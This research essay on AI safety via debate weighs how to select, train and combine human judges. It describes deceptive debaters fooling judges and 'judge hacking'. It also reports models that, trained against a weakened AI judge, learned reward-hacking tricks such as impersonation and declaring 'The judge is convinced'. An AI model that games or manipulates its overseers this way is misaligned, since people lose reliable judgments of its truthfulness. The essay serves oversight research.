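An expert who rarely changes her mind can be a safer judge when she is likely to start out right. In the earlier model of a judge with an opinion, assume the arguments moderately favour the truth (δ = 0.5). A judge who starts out right nine times in ten ends up right about 90% of the time if she is stubborn (λ = 0.5) and 81% if she is responsive (λ = 2). If she starts out right only half the time, the figures are 53% and 67%. On the hard questions debate is meant for, judges will seldom begin with a nine-in-ten chance of being right. Irving and Askell also warn that expert political forecasters may do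 worse than non-experts, though they cite other evidence that expertise reduces bias.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges, many of whom started out wrong. The debates covered little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the judges held a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. In the main debate experiment, judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, an improvement that a stubborn panel could not have made. Consultancy produced no gain.

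Judges who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 percentage points more than confident ones, but chance could explain the difference. Confidence about one question is also a poor proxy for humility or AOT, and the experiments measured neither.

### How much could selection buy?

Suppose an organisation gives applicants an AOT questionnaire and keeps the top tenth. If the scores follow a bell curve, the people it keeps will average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected truth sensitivity is then

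mean d′ + (correlation of AOT with d′) × 1.755 × (standard deviation of d′).

Hubeny and colleagues found correlations of .28 for political headlines and .37 for claims about vaccines. The standard deviations of d′ were 0.49 and 0.69. This gives

politics: 0.52 + 0.28 × 1.755 × 0.49 ≈ 0.76

vaccines: 1.21 + 0.37 × 1.755 × 0.69 ≈ 1.66.

When a judge chooses between a true claim and a false one, her accuracy is Φ(d′/√2). Selection would therefore raise accuracy from about 64% to 70% in politics and from about 80% to 88% on vaccines. Given sampling error in the correlations, accuracy after selection could be anywhere from 68% to 73% in politics and from 86% to 90% on vaccines. Selecting for intellectual humility would raise accuracy much less, to about 67% in politics and 82% on vaccines at best.

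These figures are only an illustration, because they assume that people who judge headlines well also judge debates well. They also leave out myside bias, which selecting for AOT would probably not reduce. AOT scores don't quite follow a bell curve. In the political sample, the chosen applicants would need to average 5.9 on a scale that stops at 6, so the real gain there is probably a little smaller.

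Selecting judges for high AOT would also change the group's political makeup. If AOT is as closely linked to liberal views as it was in Stanovich and Toplak's survey, about three quarters of the top-scoring tenth of applicants would be more liberal than the average applicant. An organisation that wanted both liberal and conservative judges would have to select the top scorers within each group.

### Questionnaires or practice debates?

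People applying to be judges have more reason to lie about how open-minded they are than volunteers in a psychology study do. The highest-scoring answers on an AOT questionnaire are easy to guess, and an applicant who gives them every time scores a 6, as high as the most open-minded honest applicant. If one applicant in ten did this, the fakers could fill nearly every place. The Cognitive Reflection Test is harder to fake because its questions have right answers, but applicants can look up the answers to well-known ones, such as the bat-and-ball problem.

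Scored practice measures the skill itself. We can estimate how much better it might work by treating the 80 claims in each study as an entrance test. The d′ scores had reliabilities of .68 and .85, which is roughly the correlation we would expect between people's scores on these claims and on a second set of 80. Shorter tests are less reliable, so the estimate for ten claims uses the standard correction for length. The table shows how accurately the top tenth of scorers would choose between a true claim and a false one.

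| How the organisation selects the top tenth | Politics | Vaccines |
|---|---:|---:|
| No selection | 64% | 80% |
| AOT questionnaire, answered honestly | 70% | 88% |
| Ten scored claims | 72% | 91% |
| Eighty scored claims | 78% | 94% |

On these assumptions, even ten scored claims would select slightly better judges than the questionnaire. But judging ten debates takes much longer than judging ten headlines, and one verdict may reveal less about a judge's skill because so much depends on the debaters. A judge who is right 70% of the time in the long run could easily score from 56% to 84% on 40 debates. It might make sense to use AOT for initial screening and practice debates for the final choice, provided applicants have no reason to fake the questionnaire.

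The practice set should include debates in which the deceptive debater has already fooled other judges. If the honest debater always made the better-sounding case, applicants could score full marks by siding with whoever sounded better. Applicants should give an answer before and after each debate, so that the organisers can count how often each person abandons a wrong answer and how often a right one. These counts distinguish discerning applicants from those who readily change their answers whether or not they were right. The forum post *Can we trust the judge?* similarly proposes using signal detection theory to measure debate judges and their biases.

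Irving and Askell list other conditions for a fair test. The organisers must know the answer and the judge must not, the false answer must be plausible, and the judge must be able to check some of the facts. The debaters must also avoid human signs of lying, such as taking longer to reply, because an AI might not show them.

Speaking order also affects how accurate judges are. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. An applicant who happened to judge more debates in which the honest side spoke first would therefore look more skilled than she was. The experiment on subjective questions found the opposite, a second-speaker advantage, so organisers can't correct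 for order with a fixed rule and should vary it.

Judges who score well on questions with known answers may not judge well on questions where nobody knows the answer. Irving and Askell want researchers to test whether judging ability carries over from one subject to another. They note that expertise often doesn't carry over, but think that skill at evaluating arguments might.

### Teaching open-minded thinking

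A short text can improve how well people judge headlines, at least for a few minutes. *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* (Dolan, 2025) describes two preregistered experiments by Mikey Biddlestone and colleagues, with 462 Americans recruited through Reddit and 464 people from a survey platform. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to read a message promoting actively open-minded thinking (AOT). The others got no message in the first study and a neutral word-sorting task in the second. Everyone then completed thinking-style questionnaires and judged real and fake headlines.

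In both studies, people who read the message scored higher on AOT and were better at telling real headlines from fake ones. The rise in AOT scores is weak evidence by itself, because the message said that 80% of people thought they should look for more evidence on both sides, and readers may have just repeated that opinion on the questionnaire. The improvement with headlines is harder to explain that way. However, Dolan gives no effect sizes, and the researchers tested people right after they read the message. Biddlestone says it is still unknown whether repeated exposure would make the effects last longer.

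The message might also need changing before anyone used it to train judges. It warned readers about five mistakes:

- being overconfident in their position
- failing to consider alternatives
- thinking they understand their position until someone asks them to explain it
- looking only for supporting evidence
- reading all evidence as support

All five are ways of holding on to a view for too long. A deceptive debater wants a judge who starts out right to make the opposite mistake and give up the right answer too easily. The experiments could not show whether the message made this mistake more likely, because nobody argued with the people judging headlines.

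Asking people to explain their judgments has had narrower benefits. *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes five experiments by Littrell, Meyers and Fugelsang. In the first, 136 people rated how profound ten statements were, explained their ratings in writing, and then rated the statements again. Half the statements were random nonsense and half were motivational quotations. The other four experiments, with 112 to 143 people each, repeated the procedure with similar statements, with scientific nonsense and real science, and with real and fake news.

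Explaining their ratings made people less impressed by mystical nonsense but had no effect on their ratings of scientific nonsense or fake news. Littrell thinks reflection works when people have relevant background knowledge or when the claim sounds suspicious. Even after reflection, people sometimes found false statements attributed to experts or well-known news sources nearly as convincing as true statements from anonymous sources. Making judges write down their reasons may therefore do little against a technical falsehood attributed to a respectable source. Littrell suggests asking people to think of counterarguments might work better, and a debate already supplies those.

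Training could also focus on rhetorical tricks. In the detective debates, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to make an early piece of information dominate. Together, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so an average attempt might have a smaller effect.

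The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. This suggests that spotting a trick helps, but the researchers asked about tricks only after the verdict, when judges may have been readier to call a side manipulative because they had just rejected it. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest, but that may have more to do with detective stories than with judging. Citing work on courtroom judges, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues suggest giving debate judges a checklist covering evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments, but nobody in their experiment used one.

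Calibration training may be the most promising kind of training for debate judges, though it is the least specific to open-mindedness. Michael and colleagues recommend it, along with continuous feedback, for skilled judges who are not experts in the subject. Forecasters improved with similar training, and judges' confidence already partly predicts their accuracy in debate. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. A stricter cut-off of 85% raised it only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts. If judges were better calibrated, this kind of filter might discard fewer verdicts needlessly.

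### Several judges together

If one judge is not good enough, an organisation could let several vote. By Condorcet's jury theorem, when judges make independent mistakes, a majority vote helps only if each judge is right more than half the time. If each of three judges is right 61% of the time, the majority is right 66% of the time. If each is right 41% of the time, the majority is right 37% of the time.

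Carro and colleagues report that majority votes by human judges were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than from combining votes, since individual judges in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the accuracy of the votes to 65.3%. In a separate analysis, letting human judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after).

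Using a variety of judges may matter more than using more of them. Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, some told to hold true beliefs about the topic and others false ones. In panels of seven copies of the same model, discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels made up of different models with different personas.

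The difference showed up in how often outnumbered judges gave up their answers. In the panels of copies, they gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6%. In the mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Mixed panels thus seemed better at hearing out a dissenter who was right. But the researchers varied both the models and the personas, so we can't tell which helped, and panels of people may behave differently.

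### When debaters learn what the judges miss

If judges are all of one type, debaters can tailor their arguments to that type. If training rewards whatever persuades people with high AOT scores, deceptive debaters will learn to offer evidence that looks balanced, admit small weaknesses and invite the judge to reconsider. Researchers call this *judge hacking*. Screening judges by questionnaire could make judge hacking worse by making the judges' mistakes more alike.

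To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a trick fools 80% of judges who have a certain weakness and 20% of those who don't. It would fool a majority of a three-judge panel about 90% of the time if all three have the weakness, but about 30% of the time if only one does. Having only one such judge would protect the panel less if a debater could fit several tricks into the same argument.

Training debaters doesn't necessarily favour the liar, however. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an AI judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but not as consultants became more skilled. An honest debater can also learn which weaknesses to warn the judge about.

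*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training AI models against a deliberately weakened AI judge. Without an opponent, the model learned crude tricks, including impersonation and announcing that "The judge is convinced". When an opponent could criticise the answer once, the weakened judge was still much less reliable than a standard one. Letting the first model reply to the criticism made the weakened judge nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without the reply. But the models still learned to exploit the weakened judge, whose verdicts became less reliable during training at about the same rate as the standard judge's.

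An organisation would therefore have to keep testing its judges after choosing them. Michael and colleagues propose that people continue to check an AI judge's verdicts as the debaters improve and move on to new subjects. Human judges need the same checks, because a judge who did well against last year's debaters may be easily fooled by this year's. These checks should use practice debates, including the most recent ones that deceptive debaters won.
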